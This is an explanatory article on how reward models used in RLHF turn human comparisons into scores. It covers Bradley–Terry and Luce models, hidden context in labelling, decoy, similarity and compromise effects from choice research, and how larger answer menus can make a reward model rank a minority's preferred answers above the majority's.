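# Whether reward models can represent context-dependent human preferences

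## What a reward model computes, and which parts of a choice it never sees

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one answer from an AI system and returns a single number as a score. Developers train it on people's judgements so that the answers people prefer get higher scores. They then use the scores to train a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, or to select the best of several answers from that model. The wider method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is mainly used for qualities that are easy to recognise but hard to define, such as clarity, tact or a good tone.

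When an annotator (a person who judges answers to produce training data) chooses between two answers, the choice depends on more than the prompt and the answers themselves. It also depends on the wording of the question the annotator is asked, the design of the form, and usually the annotator's idea of who wants the answer and why. Anything of this kind that affects a judgement is called context here, and the usual reward model has no input for it. How much that matters depends on how strongly context affects people's judgements, what the developer wants the score for, and whether a given effect is a mistake or has a good reason.

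### From comparisons to a score

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model on sample conversations until it can follow instructions. They then collect human comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to them. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the policy moves from the starting model. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that established this procedure, used about 10,000 examples in the first step, 33,000 prompts in the second and 31,000 in the third. A simpler way to use the scores is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest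 score.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered comparisons for its early assistants. At each turn of a conversation, a crowdworker saw two answers and chose one to continue with. The crowdworker also rated the strength of the preference on a scale, but the researchers dropped comparisons at the weakest setting and gave the rest equal weight, reducing each to a binary label such as "answer A is better than answer B".

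The standard way to turn such labels into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of answer A. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring A to B equal the score of A minus the score of B. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 0.8 and the model predicts that 69% of judgements will favour A. The network is usually a language model with one small extra layer that converts its final internal state into the score r.

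Training consists of lowering the average of this loss over all the labels:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen answer) − r(x, rejected answer)).

With the scores above and natural logarithms, the loss is 0.37 for a label favoring A and 1.17 for a label favoring B, so less expected labels change the scores more. The formula uses only the difference between scores, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a developer could therefore add any function of the prompt to every score without changing the predictions. A score of 1.0 has no meaning on its own, and it is not the probability that an answer is correct.

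Giving each answer a single score also means that the predictions for A against B and B against C determine the prediction for A against C. The score difference between A and C is the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. These differences are log-odds, so the odds of A over C must equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 7 to 3 in each case, so the odds of A over C must be 49 to 9, and the model must predict that A beats C 84.5% of the time. If annotators prefer A to C only 75% of the time, no three scores can fit all three percentages, and more data will not help. This rule applies to pairs, and the matching assumption for larger sets of options is Luce's axiom, under which the odds of choosing A over B do not depend on which other options are available.

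As of 2026, developers use two other sources of reward alongside reward models. A program can check many answers in mathematics and coding, and developers train directly on the result. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes training an NVIDIA model with these verifiable rewards in the primary stage of reinforcement learning, followed by a separate RLHF stage. Where no program can check the answer, many developers use an AI judge, a language model that reads the answers and gives a verdict (technical reports often call it a generative reward model). *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checkers for logic and code, and for open-ended tasks it uses a judge that compares each answer with a fixed reference answer. *GLM-5* (2026) combines rules, trained scoring models and AI judges. Its stated reason is that trained scorers give a steady signal but are easier for the policy to exploit, while judges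 are harder to exploit but give less consistent verdicts.

Evidence on which scorer is better is mixed. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), policies trained with AI judges outperformed those trained with ordinary reward models and those trained with rule-based checks. But Lambert notes that AI judges tend to trail ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Among ordinary reward models, Bradley–Terry training still "dominates current practice", according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026). Changing the scorer does not remove the human labels. NVIDIA trained the judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) partly on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons, and on votes from Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. The judge's training data therefore also reflects whatever context shaped those choices.

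### What goes in and what stays out

A reward model r(x, y) takes the prompt x and the answer y as inputs, and receives nothing else from the labelling session. The prompt includes the earlier turns of the conversation, any standing instructions from the developer, and whatever users have disclosed about themselves, so a developer can give the model some context by writing it into the prompt. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* and found that existing models predict preferences better with the added text, though they do not take full account of it.

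| Context | How it enters a labelling session | What the score receives |
|---|---|---|
| Menu (the set of options on offer) | The annotator judges A against B | A alone |
| Order | One answer comes first on the screen | Nothing |
| Wording of the question | Bai and colleagues asked for the more helpful answer in one dataset and the more harmful one in another | Nothing, beyond what the prompt gives away |
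| Rating scale | The form offers several degrees of preference | Usually only which answer won |
| Annotator | About 20 crowdworkers produced some 80% of the data at one stage of the same project | Nothing |
| Purpose | The annotator has a beginner or an expert in mind | Nothing, unless the prompt mentions it |

The first row needs explaining because reward models do train on pairs. The rival answer affects the loss, and through it the network's weights, but it is not an input to r. After training, A gets the same score whatever it is compared with. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this property "context-free" and lists it among the limitations of Bradley–Terry models. Each label records only that A beat B, but the score is then used as a general rating of A. Lambert stresses in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, that the chosen answer is often not correct, only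 better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong.

The visible text can reveal some of the context, as in the question-wording row. Conversations in which a crowdworker tries to provoke a harmful answer look different from ordinary requests for help, so a reward model can partly infer from the prompt which question the annotator was answering. Context causes problems only to the extent that the visible text doesn't reveal it. Researchers call the unrevealed part hidden context, which is information that affected a label but that the reward model never gets.

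### The cost of a missing context

Suppose annotators compare two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. When the question they are asked is worded one way, 80% prefer A, and when it is worded another way, 40% do. Each wording supplies half the labels, and the reward model's input doesn't show which wording was used. The model can make only one prediction for this pair, and the prediction with the lowest average loss is the overall frequency, 60%. That is 20 points too low for the first wording and 20 points too high for the second. The score of A minus the score of B should be +1.39 for the first wording and −0.41 for the second, but training produces +0.41 for both, so the model scores A above B even under the second wording, where most annotators prefer B.

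Information theory gives the general price. Let L be the label, C the context, and Z the prompt together with its two answers. For any predictor that receives only Z, the expected log loss is the entropy H(L | Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains once Z is known, plus a term that measures the distance between the predictions and the true frequencies. That term is never negative, and it vanishes when the predictor reports the true frequencies, so the lowest possible loss is H(L | Z). A predictor that also receives the context can get down to H(L | Z, C). The difference,

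H(L | Z) − H(L | Z, C) = I(L; C | Z),

is by definition the mutual information between label and context given the pair. *From Association to Decision Value* (2026) sets out the same few lines for robots that learn from demonstrations, where the missing variable is the robot's goal.

In the example, the entropy of a 60–40 split is 0.971 bits. The entropies under the separate wordings are 0.722 and 0.971 bits, which average 0.846. A model that doesn't see the wording therefore loses about 0.12 more bits per label than one that does, roughly an eighth of its total loss. This added loss can range from zero, when the wording makes no difference, to one bit, when annotators split evenly overall and the wording alone decides every choice. The figure is a minimum because it assumes a predictor that need not obey the product rule. A reward model's scores must obey that rule across all the answers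 they cover, and a real network trained on finite data may do worse still.

More labels from the same source make the 60% estimate more precise but do not lower this floor. The 60% also depends partly on how often each wording happened to appear in the data. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) makes the general point that a predictor that discards part of its history pools the cases it cannot tell apart, weighting each by how often it occurred in training. Here, if the first wording supplied less than a quarter of the labels, the overall preference for A would fall below 50% and the model would rank B first, even though no annotator had changed their mind.

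The usual quality checks can miss this. A prediction of 60% is perfectly calibrated on the pooled labels, since A wins 60% of the time, and the fault appears only when someone splits the test data by wording. Rates of agreement between judges don't reveal it either. Bai and colleagues report about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports about 73% among the people who labelled InstructGPT's training data. Such figures lump together careless clicks, real differences between people, and context. A pair that splits 60–40 under both wordings looks the same in the pooled data as the pair in the example, although a model loses no accuracy on that pair by ignoring the wording.

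Log loss is also not the only reasonable measure, and the right choice depends on what the score is for. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, prove that mutual information is the only measure of the value of extra information that meets one natural condition, but only when the outcome has more than two possible values. A two-way label leaves room for other measures. In the example, a model that knew the wording would guess right 70% of the time, against 60% for a model that didn't. If A had instead been chosen 80% of the time under one wording and 60% under the other, knowing the wording would not improve accuracy, because A is the best guess in both cases, but it would still reduce log loss by about 0.03 bits.

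### Three tests of representation

The claim that a reward model represents human preferences can mean at least three things, and a score can satisfy one but not another.

A reward model passes the prediction test if its score gives the right probability for the choice people make in a given context. Bai and colleagues treat this as a reward model's job. They found that models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. Those results are for pooled labels. The prediction test is stricter because it applies to each context separately, and the model in the two-wording example fails it under both wordings.

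A reward model passes the optimisation test if its scores rank answers well enough to train or select on. In one respect this test is easier to pass, because if a change of wording moves the preference for A from 80% to 60%, best-of-N sampling picks A either way. Reinforcement learning, however, weighs the size of a score gap against the penalty for drifting from the starting model, so a gap of the wrong size can push the policy too far even when the ranking is right. Training also leads the policy towards answers unlike the ones that annotators judged. Bai and colleagues trusted their scores only within the range where they had checked calibration, and they saw significant failures when the policy reached much higher scores. In the 2026 lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert calls the general problem objective mismatch, meaning that developers fit a reward model to classify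 comparisons correctly but then use it to produce a good policy. The lecture describes a high score on a benchmark of comparisons as "a proxy for a proxy".

The value test is whether the score represents what the person cares about. Economists have known since Amartya Sen's work in the 1970s that a choice is not the same thing as a preference. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers that lying is not helpful, yet the crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. A reward model that scores such answers highly predicts its annotators' choices correctly, even though nobody wants a dead link. The developer's instructions can also cause a mismatch. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because "this is what we really care about".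 Even a perfect predictor of the training labels would therefore have scored answers by the wrong priorities.

A score can also do worse on the prediction test but better on the value test. For example, if annotators favour whichever answer comes first on the screen, a score that ignores position predicts their choices less well but is a better guide to what they want. But a score that ignores the reader does worse on both tests if annotators favour a technical answer because the reader is a doctor.

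## How other options change a person's choice between two

A context-free score implies that the other available answers don't change the odds that a person prefers A to B. Researchers have tested this assumption since the 1960s, mostly by asking people to choose among consumer goods, and it regularly fails in three ways. A new option can take most of its support from a similar option. It can increase the share of an option that is clearly better than the new one. It can also make an existing option more popular by turning it into the middle choice. The first effect requires only a modest change to the model, but the other two can require scores that depend on the full set of options.

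### Luce's axiom and the single score

Write P(A; S) for the probability that a person chooses A from the menu S. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959 that, for any two options A and B and any two menus S and T that contain both,

P(A; S) / P(B; S) = P(A; T) / P(B; T).

If none of these probabilities is zero, the axiom leads directly to one score per option. Pick any option R as a reference, and let v(A) be the odds of choosing A over R when those two are the whole menu, so that v(R) = 1. In any larger menu that includes R, the axiom gives P(A; S) = v(A) × P(R; S). The probabilities in a menu add up to 1, so P(R; S) must equal 1 / Σ v(B), where the sum runs over every option B in the menu. Hence

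P(A; S) = v(A) / Σ v(B).

If the menu lacks R, add it, apply the formula and take it out again. The axiom keeps the ratios among the remaining options the same, so the formula still holds. Setting r(A) = log v(A) gives

P(A; S) = e^(r(A)) / Σ e^(r(B)),

and for a menu of two this is the Bradley–Terry model. The argument also works in reverse. Under this formula the odds of A over B are e^(r(A) − r(B)), which does not depend on the rest of the menu, so anyone who adopts the formula has adopted Luce's axiom.

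One consequence is that a new option must draw choosers from the existing options in proportion to their shares. If A has 60% and B has 40%, and a new option attracts 20% of choosers, A must fall to 48% and B to 32%. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982) note in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* that marketing researchers built this rule into their forecasts for soft drinks and packaged goods, although cases where it failed were not hard to find.

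### Similar options split their support

The best-known case comes from the economist Gérard Debreu's 1960 review of Luce's book. Debreu imagined a listener who chooses a recording of a Debussy quartet over a recording of a Beethoven symphony 60% of the time. The listener is then offered a second recording of the symphony, by the same orchestra under another conductor, and likes it exactly as much as the first. The strengths v are in the ratio 3 : 2 : 2, so Luce's formula cuts Debussy's share to 3/7, or 43%. The listener, who preferred Debussy, would now usually pick Beethoven just because there are two recordings of the symphony. Debussy would more plausibly keep about 60%, with the two Beethoven recordings dividing the other 40%.

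Economists usually retell this example with buses. A commuter is equally likely to take the car or a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its color. Luce's formula gives each option a probability of one third. In practice, the car should keep its probability of one half and each bus should get one quarter, so the odds of the car over the red bus double from 1 : 1 to 2 : 1.

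Both stories are thought experiments, but Huber and colleagues cite experimental evidence from the 1970s for this similarity effect, in both individual choices and the combined choices of groups. Amos Tversky's 1972 account, elimination by aspects, explains the effect without assuming that the chooser makes a mistake. The chooser picks one desirable feature at a time and discards the options that lack it. Features that two options share cannot separate them, so near-duplicates survive or drop out together and compete mainly with each other. A developer can easily produce near-duplicate AI answers by sampling the same policy several times.

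### A worse option can help a better one

Huber and colleagues reported a stranger effect after asking 153 business students to choose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, camera films and television sets, each described by two numbers. In one problem, one six-pack of beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, and another cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70, so neither was better on both counts. The researchers then added a third at $3.00 with a rating of 70. It is worse than the $2.60 beer because it costs more for the same quality, but it is still rated higher than the $1.80 beer. Researchers call the added option the decoy, the option that is clearly superior to it (the $2.60 beer) the target, and the remaining option (the $1.80 beer) the competitor.

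Students chose the decoys only about 2% of the time, but the decoys changed their choices among the other options. Adding a decoy raised one car's share from 44% to 66%. Across the six categories, the target gained 9.2 percentage points on average, and its share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons. This is now known as the attraction effect. It was weaker when 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with a decoy and 53% without. The researchers attributed the smaller difference to students repeating their earlier answers.

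One of their explanations is that a decoy with a very low quality rating widens the range of quality among the options, which may make the competitor's advantage in quality look smaller. But decoys that widened the range further did not have a larger effect, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Another is that people may compare the options in pairs and count wins, in which case the target gains an easy win over the decoy.

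Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposed that people who are unsure what they want look for a choice they can justify, and that beating another option outright is a good justification. To test this, Simonson told some of 372 students that their classmates would evaluate their choices and might ask for reasons, and promised the others confidentiality. In the confidential group, 42% chose a $1.90 beer when the decoy favoured it and 26% did when the decoy favoured its rival, a difference of 16 percentage points. Among students who expected to explain themselves, the shares were 44% and 11%, a difference of 33 points. Annotators who know a supervisor will check their work may be in a similar position.

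### The middle option gains

Simonson also showed that an option can gain share simply by being in the middle, and called this the compromise effect. The same students chose among calculators in which more functions came with a higher risk of needing repair, from 8 functions and a 1% risk to 40 functions and a 9% risk. Each student saw three neighbouring models from this range. When the 16-function calculator was the middle option, 48% of students chose it, compared with 26% when it was at one end. Across 11 products in five categories, a product's share was on average about 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and the difference was statistically significant for nine of the products.

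An experiment with calculator batteries isolated the effect of a third option by making that option unavailable. Students could choose a battery with a 12-hour life and a 2% chance of corrosion or one with a 14-hour life and a 4% chance. The form also described a third battery but stated that it was unavailable. In one group, the unavailable battery lasted 10 hours and never corroded, and 66% of students chose the 12-hour battery. In the other group, the unavailable battery lasted 16 hours and had a 6% chance of corrosion, and 40% chose the 12-hour battery.

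Simonson again explains the compromise effect by the reasons people can give for their choice. Someone who doesn't know which attribute matters more can defend the middle option as offering some of both, and choosing it limits the worst possible mistake. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the attraction effect. When people expected to justify their choice, the compromise effect was only 2.6 points stronger on average, which was not statistically significant, although a pilot study with 147 students had found a clear difference.

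### From one score to scores that depend on the menu

These effects differ in how far they force a modeller away from one score per option.

| Model | What decides the choice | Luce's axiom | Regularity | Effects it can fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per option | Fixed scores in Luce's formula | Always holds | Always holds | None of the three |
| Random utility with correlated utilities | The highest of several utilities that vary together | Can fail | Always holds | Similarity, and some compromise effects |
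| Menu-dependent score | A score that takes the other options as input | Can fail | Can fail | All three, if the score is flexible enough |

In a random utility model, each chooser takes the option with the highest utility, and utilities vary at random across people or occasions. Luce's formula is a special case in which each utility is a fixed score plus random noise, drawn independently for each option from a Gumbel distribution. The red and blue buses violate the independence assumption. A commuter who feels like taking the red bus today would be just as happy with the blue one, so their utilities should rise and fall together.

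Letting them do so solves the problem. Suppose all three utilities follow normal distributions with the same mean and variance, the car's utility is independent of the others, and the correlation between the two buses is ρ. The car's share in the three-way choice is then

1/4 + arcsin((1 + ρ)/2) / (2π).

The probability that a person chooses the car over both buses is 33% when the correlation ρ is 0 and 45% when ρ is 0.9, and it approaches 50% as ρ approaches 1. In a choice between the car and just one of the buses, the probability is 50% whatever the value of ρ.

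Correlation between utilities also deals with a problem that dominance creates for single scores, even when people choose between only two options. Suppose nobody chooses the decoy over the target, but some people choose the decoy over the competitor, and some choose the competitor over the target. Huber and colleagues point out that the gap between the target's and decoy's scores must then be infinite while the other two gaps are finite, which is impossible on one scale. But a random utility model fits all three pairs if the target's utility is always slightly above the decoy's and both vary relative to the competitor's.

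But no random utility model can explain a target whose own share rises. All such models obey regularity, the condition that adding an option to a menu never raises the probability of choosing an existing one. To prove it, take an option X in a menu S, and let T be a larger menu that contains everything in S. On each occasion every option has a utility, and these utilities do not depend on the menu. Ignoring ties, if X has the highest utility in T, it also has the highest utility in S, because every option in S is in T as well. So the occasions on which X wins in T are a subset of those on which it wins in S, and

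P(X; T) ≤ P(X; S).

The proof makes no assumption about how the utilities are distributed or correlated, so changing their distribution or correlation cannot account for a rise in share from 44% to 66%. According to Huber and colleagues, Luce wrote in 1977 that regularity was the only general property of choice probabilities that experiments had not yet refuted.

A rise in the target's own share is a stronger finding than a rise relative to the competitor, because the first violates regularity while the second violates only a more demanding consistency condition. Castillo points out that researchers have called both the "attraction effect". In a web survey of 4,033 people reported in *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014), 71% chose the competing television and 29% the target when there was no decoy. With a decoy, 56% chose the competitor, 28% the target and 16% the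 decoy. Among people who chose one of the original two, the target's share rose from 29% to 33%, which contradicts Luce's axiom, but its share of all choices did not rise. A random utility model can fit these figures if most people who chose the decoy would otherwise have chosen the competitor. The researchers count the result as an attraction effect only after assuming that everyone who chose the decoy answered at random and adjusting the other shares accordingly.

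The compromise effect usually concerns relative shares too. In Simonson's study, when televisions were on offer at $503, $350 and $299, with better pictures at higher prices, 51% of people chose the $350 set and 23% the $299 set. When a $146 set replaced the $503 one, 43% chose the $350 set and 48% the $299 set. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Ugander (2017), in *Comparison-Based Choices*, argue that the effect leaves the ranking of the two inner options, here the $350 and $299 sets, undefined until someone specifies the menu. That is right for a single person with a fixed ranking, but in a population whose rankings differ, the more popular of the two options can change with the menu even if nobody's ranking does.

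Rankings that differ between people but stay fixed for each person could produce these numbers, but only if nearly everyone who chose the $503 set preferred the $299 set to the $350 set, which is hard to believe. The 48% who chose the $299 set from the second menu must prefer it to the $350 set, so from the first menu they would have chosen either the $299 set or the $503 set. Only 23% chose the $299 set from that menu, so at least 25% must have chosen the $503 set, whose total share was 26%. Fixed rankings cannot explain the battery result at all, provided the menu means the options that people can actually choose.

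The remaining approach is to let the score depend on the menu. *Learning Choice Functions* (Pfannschmidt, Gupta and Hüllermeier, 2019) writes such a score as U(x, C), where x is the option being scored and C is the other options. If U is unrestricted, this score can fit any pattern of choices, so a good fit is not evidence for it. More specific rules predict particular effects. One rule in *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) averages a chooser's attention across attributes and scores each option by its rank on each attribute. It can produce the attraction effect but not the compromise effect.

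Menu effects can also occur when people's values stay the same. *Associative Networks in Decision Making* (Li, Tang and Zhang, 2026) presents a model in which each person has a fixed ranking but notices only some of the options, and noticing one can bring another to mind. This can produce both the attraction effect and its opposite, in which a decoy hurts the option it resembles.

### Whether the effects survive in words

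Simonson, like Huber and colleagues, described products almost entirely in numbers, whereas AI answers are written in words. This difference seems to matter a great deal for the attraction effect. Frederick and colleagues ran 38 studies that varied how people learned about the options. When every attribute was a bare number, they found a significant attraction effect in four of five cases. When numbers came with pictures or verbal descriptions, they found it in two of five. In the other 27 studies, where people tasted drinks, looked at photographs or read descriptions without a full set of numbers, they never found it.

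| Choice | How people learned about quality or odds | Target's share without decoy | Target's share with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Number | 14% | 28% |
| Gamble | Shaded wheel | 24% | 26% |
| Orange juice | Number | 26% | 56% |
| Orange juice | Number and words | 14% | 26% |
| Orange juice | Words | 26% | 22% |
| Restaurant | Words | 47% | 49% |
| Film, with its poor sequel as decoy | Title and short description | 44% | 36% |

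The restaurant study repeated a 1998 experiment with more than twice as many people. In the original, the target's share had risen from 38% to 61%. In the orange juice study, the decoy made the target the middle option in both price and quality, so the compromise effect should also have favoured it. Yet the target's share did not rise when people read about quality in words.

Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reached a similar result. They tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect, across 23 types of product, and got 11 reliable effects, significantly fewer than expected from the statistical power of their studies. With verbal descriptions or pictures, the effect appeared no more often than expected by chance.

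Sometimes the decoy hurt the target, which Frederick and colleagues call a repulsion effect. A well-known brand of bottled water fell from 70% to 52% when a brand named Duck Fart Spring Water was added. One possible reason is that an unpleasant option makes similar options less appealing. Only 2% chose the new brand, so the competitor rose from 30% to 46%, which also violates regularity, but with the competitor gaining instead of the target. This was the only significant repulsion effect in the 27 studies without full numbers. A similar result with pictures of television screens disappeared in the larger web survey, so Frederick and colleagues have little evidence for their suggestion that repulsion may be more common than attraction outside numerical tasks.

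Defenders of the attraction effect replied that these tests looked for it under the wrong conditions. Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, argued that a decoy will fail when people care more about something else or don't notice that one option dominates another, and that the effect often appears when price is an attribute. Huber and colleagues published a list of necessary conditions in 2014. According to Rath and colleagues, Trendl and colleagues met all of those conditions in a 2021 study with films and found an effect of exactly zero. Rath and colleagues suspect that some failed tests used decoys that the target did not truly dominate. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) add that experimenters had shown the effect only where people were close to indifferent between the two main options.

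These conditions make the effect less general, but it could still matter for annotators. A decoy is most likely to work when the annotator has no firm preference, which may happen when two answers from the same policy are close in quality. A rating form with numerical scores for accuracy and clarity would also make the task more like the original experiments. Otherwise, clear dominance between written answers will be fairly rare. It requires something like a copy of one answer with an added mistake, and even then the film and restaurant results suggest little or no gain for the better version.

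Of these tests, the ones using film, restaurant and juice descriptions are the most similar to people judging text, though not very similar. Each description was well under a hundred words, and many participants would have already known the films. An annotator who reads several paragraphs has more to weigh, which could hide the fact that one answer dominates another, or make the annotator look harder for an easy reason to choose. The similarity effect is more likely to carry over, because it requires only two answers that appeal to the same people for the same reasons. It doesn't depend on numbers or on people being unsure what they want.

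## What a reward model learns from choices among three or more answers

Most reward models train on pairs, but some developers have asked annotators to pick the best of several answers. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators choose among four, because a person who has already read the prompt can judge a few more answers with little extra effort. They fitted the scores with Luce's formula, and *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) still uses it for best-of-several labels. Similar answers violate the axiom behind the formula, just as the red and blue buses do, so the reward model can give the less popular kind of answer the higher score.

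### How a majority loses

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with a simple population in *RLHF and IIA*. (IIA stands for independence of irrelevant alternatives, another name for Luce's axiom.) Suppose 60% of people want one kind of answer and 40% want another, as conservatives and liberals might with political commentary. People like all answers of their preferred kind equally, so they pick among them at random. If they are offered two answers of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the majority splits between its two answers, which get 30% of the choices each, while the minority's answer gets 40%.

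With enough labels, the model's predicted shares match these shares. The minority's answer has a share of 0.4 and each of the others has 0.3, so its score must be higher than theirs by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If the menu had one answer of each kind, the shares would be 0.6 and 0.4, and the majority's answer would score higher by ln(3/2), or 0.41. The scores from the three-answer menu imply that only 43% of people would choose the majority's answer from a pair, but 60% would.

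Reinforcement learning can turn a gap of 0.29 into a large change in behavior. The best policy under the usual penalty multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the gap multiplies the odds of the minority's kind of answer by about 18. A policy that started out giving the majority's kind 80% of the time would end up giving it 18% of the time.

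### When the scores reverse

In practice the policy usually writes the menus, so their make-up varies. Let p be the majority's share of the population, K the number of answers per menu, and ζ the probability that the policy writes an answer of the majority's kind. Proposition 4 in *RLHF and IIA* states that, with enough data and at least three answers per menu, training favours the minority's kind if

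p < F(ζ), where F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K).

F is the average share of majority-kind answers on mixed menus, which contain both kinds. It excludes other menus because a choice among answers of one kind doesn't show which kind people prefer. The denominator is the probability of a mixed menu, and the numerator is the overall share ζ minus the part from menus with only majority-kind answers.

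The threshold is F because, when both kinds have equal scores, Luce's formula makes every answer on a menu equally likely to win and so predicts that the majority's kind will win with average probability F. Annotators actually choose that kind with probability p, however many copies are on offer. If p is below F, the prediction is too high, and training corrects it by pushing the score of the majority's kind below the minority's.

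The table gives the share of the population that the majority must exceed for its kind to get the higher score.

| Answers per menu | Policy writes the majority's kind 50% of the time | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 60% | 65% |
| 4 | 50% | 66% | 73% |
| 9 | 50% | 77% | 86% |

Pairs are safe in this model because a mixed pair always holds one answer of each kind. With larger menus, the threshold rises as the policy gets better at writing what most people want, because the menus then contain more answers of the popular kind, which compete with one another. This is awkward for developers who keep collecting labels on the improving policy's answers, as Ziegler and colleagues did for summaries.

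Xu and colleagues also simulated a 60% majority and a policy that starts at 80%. After training on enough pairs, the policy consistently wrote the majority's kind of answer, but with larger menus it consistently wrote the minority's. The threshold for exactly three answers is also 60%, so the proposition does not settle that case. They prove the same result for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The simulated collapse is so complete partly because their set-up gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty as the dataset grows. With a fixed penalty, the policy would shift in the same direction but might not go all the way.

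### A test with a language model

To check that the problem also affects neural networks trained on text, Xu and colleagues fitted reward models built on a very small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used one prompt, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?", and sampled answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to be brief, and from GPT-4, which gave more detail. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer in 30% of the choices and an informative one in the other 70%. The simulated annotators picked a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time, whether they had two answers to choose from or four.

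One training set had 800 pairs, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The other had 800 menus of four, each with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. On 1,000 new pairs, the reward model trained on pairs predicted the simulated choice about 70% of the time and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The reward model trained on menus predicted the choice less often than the 50% expected from guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

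This result is expected, because GPT-4 supplied 75% of the answers on each four-answer menu but annotators chose its answers only 70% of the time. The fitted scores should therefore favour GPT-3.5 by ln(9/7), or about 0.25. If annotators had chosen GPT-4 80% of the time, the scores should have stayed in the right order, although the gap would still have been too small. The experiment therefore shows what happens when GPT-4's share of choices is just below the 75% threshold, on menus designed to have three similar answers.

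Xu and colleagues' experiment does not show how often real labels cause a reversal. They report only one prompt, though they say others gave similar results, and their instructions created the two groups of annotators. Real people's tastes may be less sharply divided, and they may care which of three similar answers they get. In the OpenAI project, people did choose among four answers, and a policy trained on 5,000 of these choices produced continuations that people preferred to the untrained model's 86% of the time. The reward model therefore did not fail altogether, but a comparison with an untrained model would not reveal whether it ranked some popular kinds of answer in the wrong order.

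### Scores made from probabilities

Some methods fail even with pairs of answers because they use the policy's own log-probability for an answer as its score. Xu and colleagues examine two such methods, inclusive learning and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). Inclusive learning is meant to produce a policy that reflects the spread of preferences in the population. SLiC trains the policy to give the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one by a set margin.

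Take inclusive learning with the same 60–40 population and one answer of each kind in every pair. The method learns that any single answer of the majority's kind should be 1.5 times as probable as any single answer of the minority's. But the policy's total probability for a kind also depends on how many answers of that kind there are. With 10 possible answers of the majority's kind and M of the minority's, the majority's kind gets

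15 / (15 + M)

of the total. That is the intended 60% when M is 10, but 13% when M is 100 and 1.5% when M is 1,000. Nobody's choice between two answers depends on M. SLiC fails in the same way as M grows.

DPO avoids this on pairs because its score is based on the ratio of an answer's new probability to its starting probability. If the starting policy spreads a fixed probability over more wordings, each wording is less likely both before and after training, and the ratio stays the same.

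Xu and colleagues suggest that methods based on log-probability will favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words can be phrased in far more ways than one that takes ten. They did not test this on a language model.

### Rankings split into pairs

Xu and colleagues mention a possible remedy: converting a choice from a large menu into several pairwise labels. This does not help if the annotator named only the best answer. In the three-answer example, a developer could record the winner as beating each of the other two. An answer of the kind the majority prefers would then beat the minority's answer 30% of the time and lose to it 40% of the time, which gives the same wrong gap of ln(4/3). When a policy writes the menus, the threshold is again F.

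A full ranking is more useful, because it also records what the 40% think of the majority's answers and what the 60% think of the minority's. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, labellers ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass, because pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated. They instead processed all the pairs from a prompt together and averaged their losses, so that a ranking of nine answers did not count six times as much as a ranking of four.

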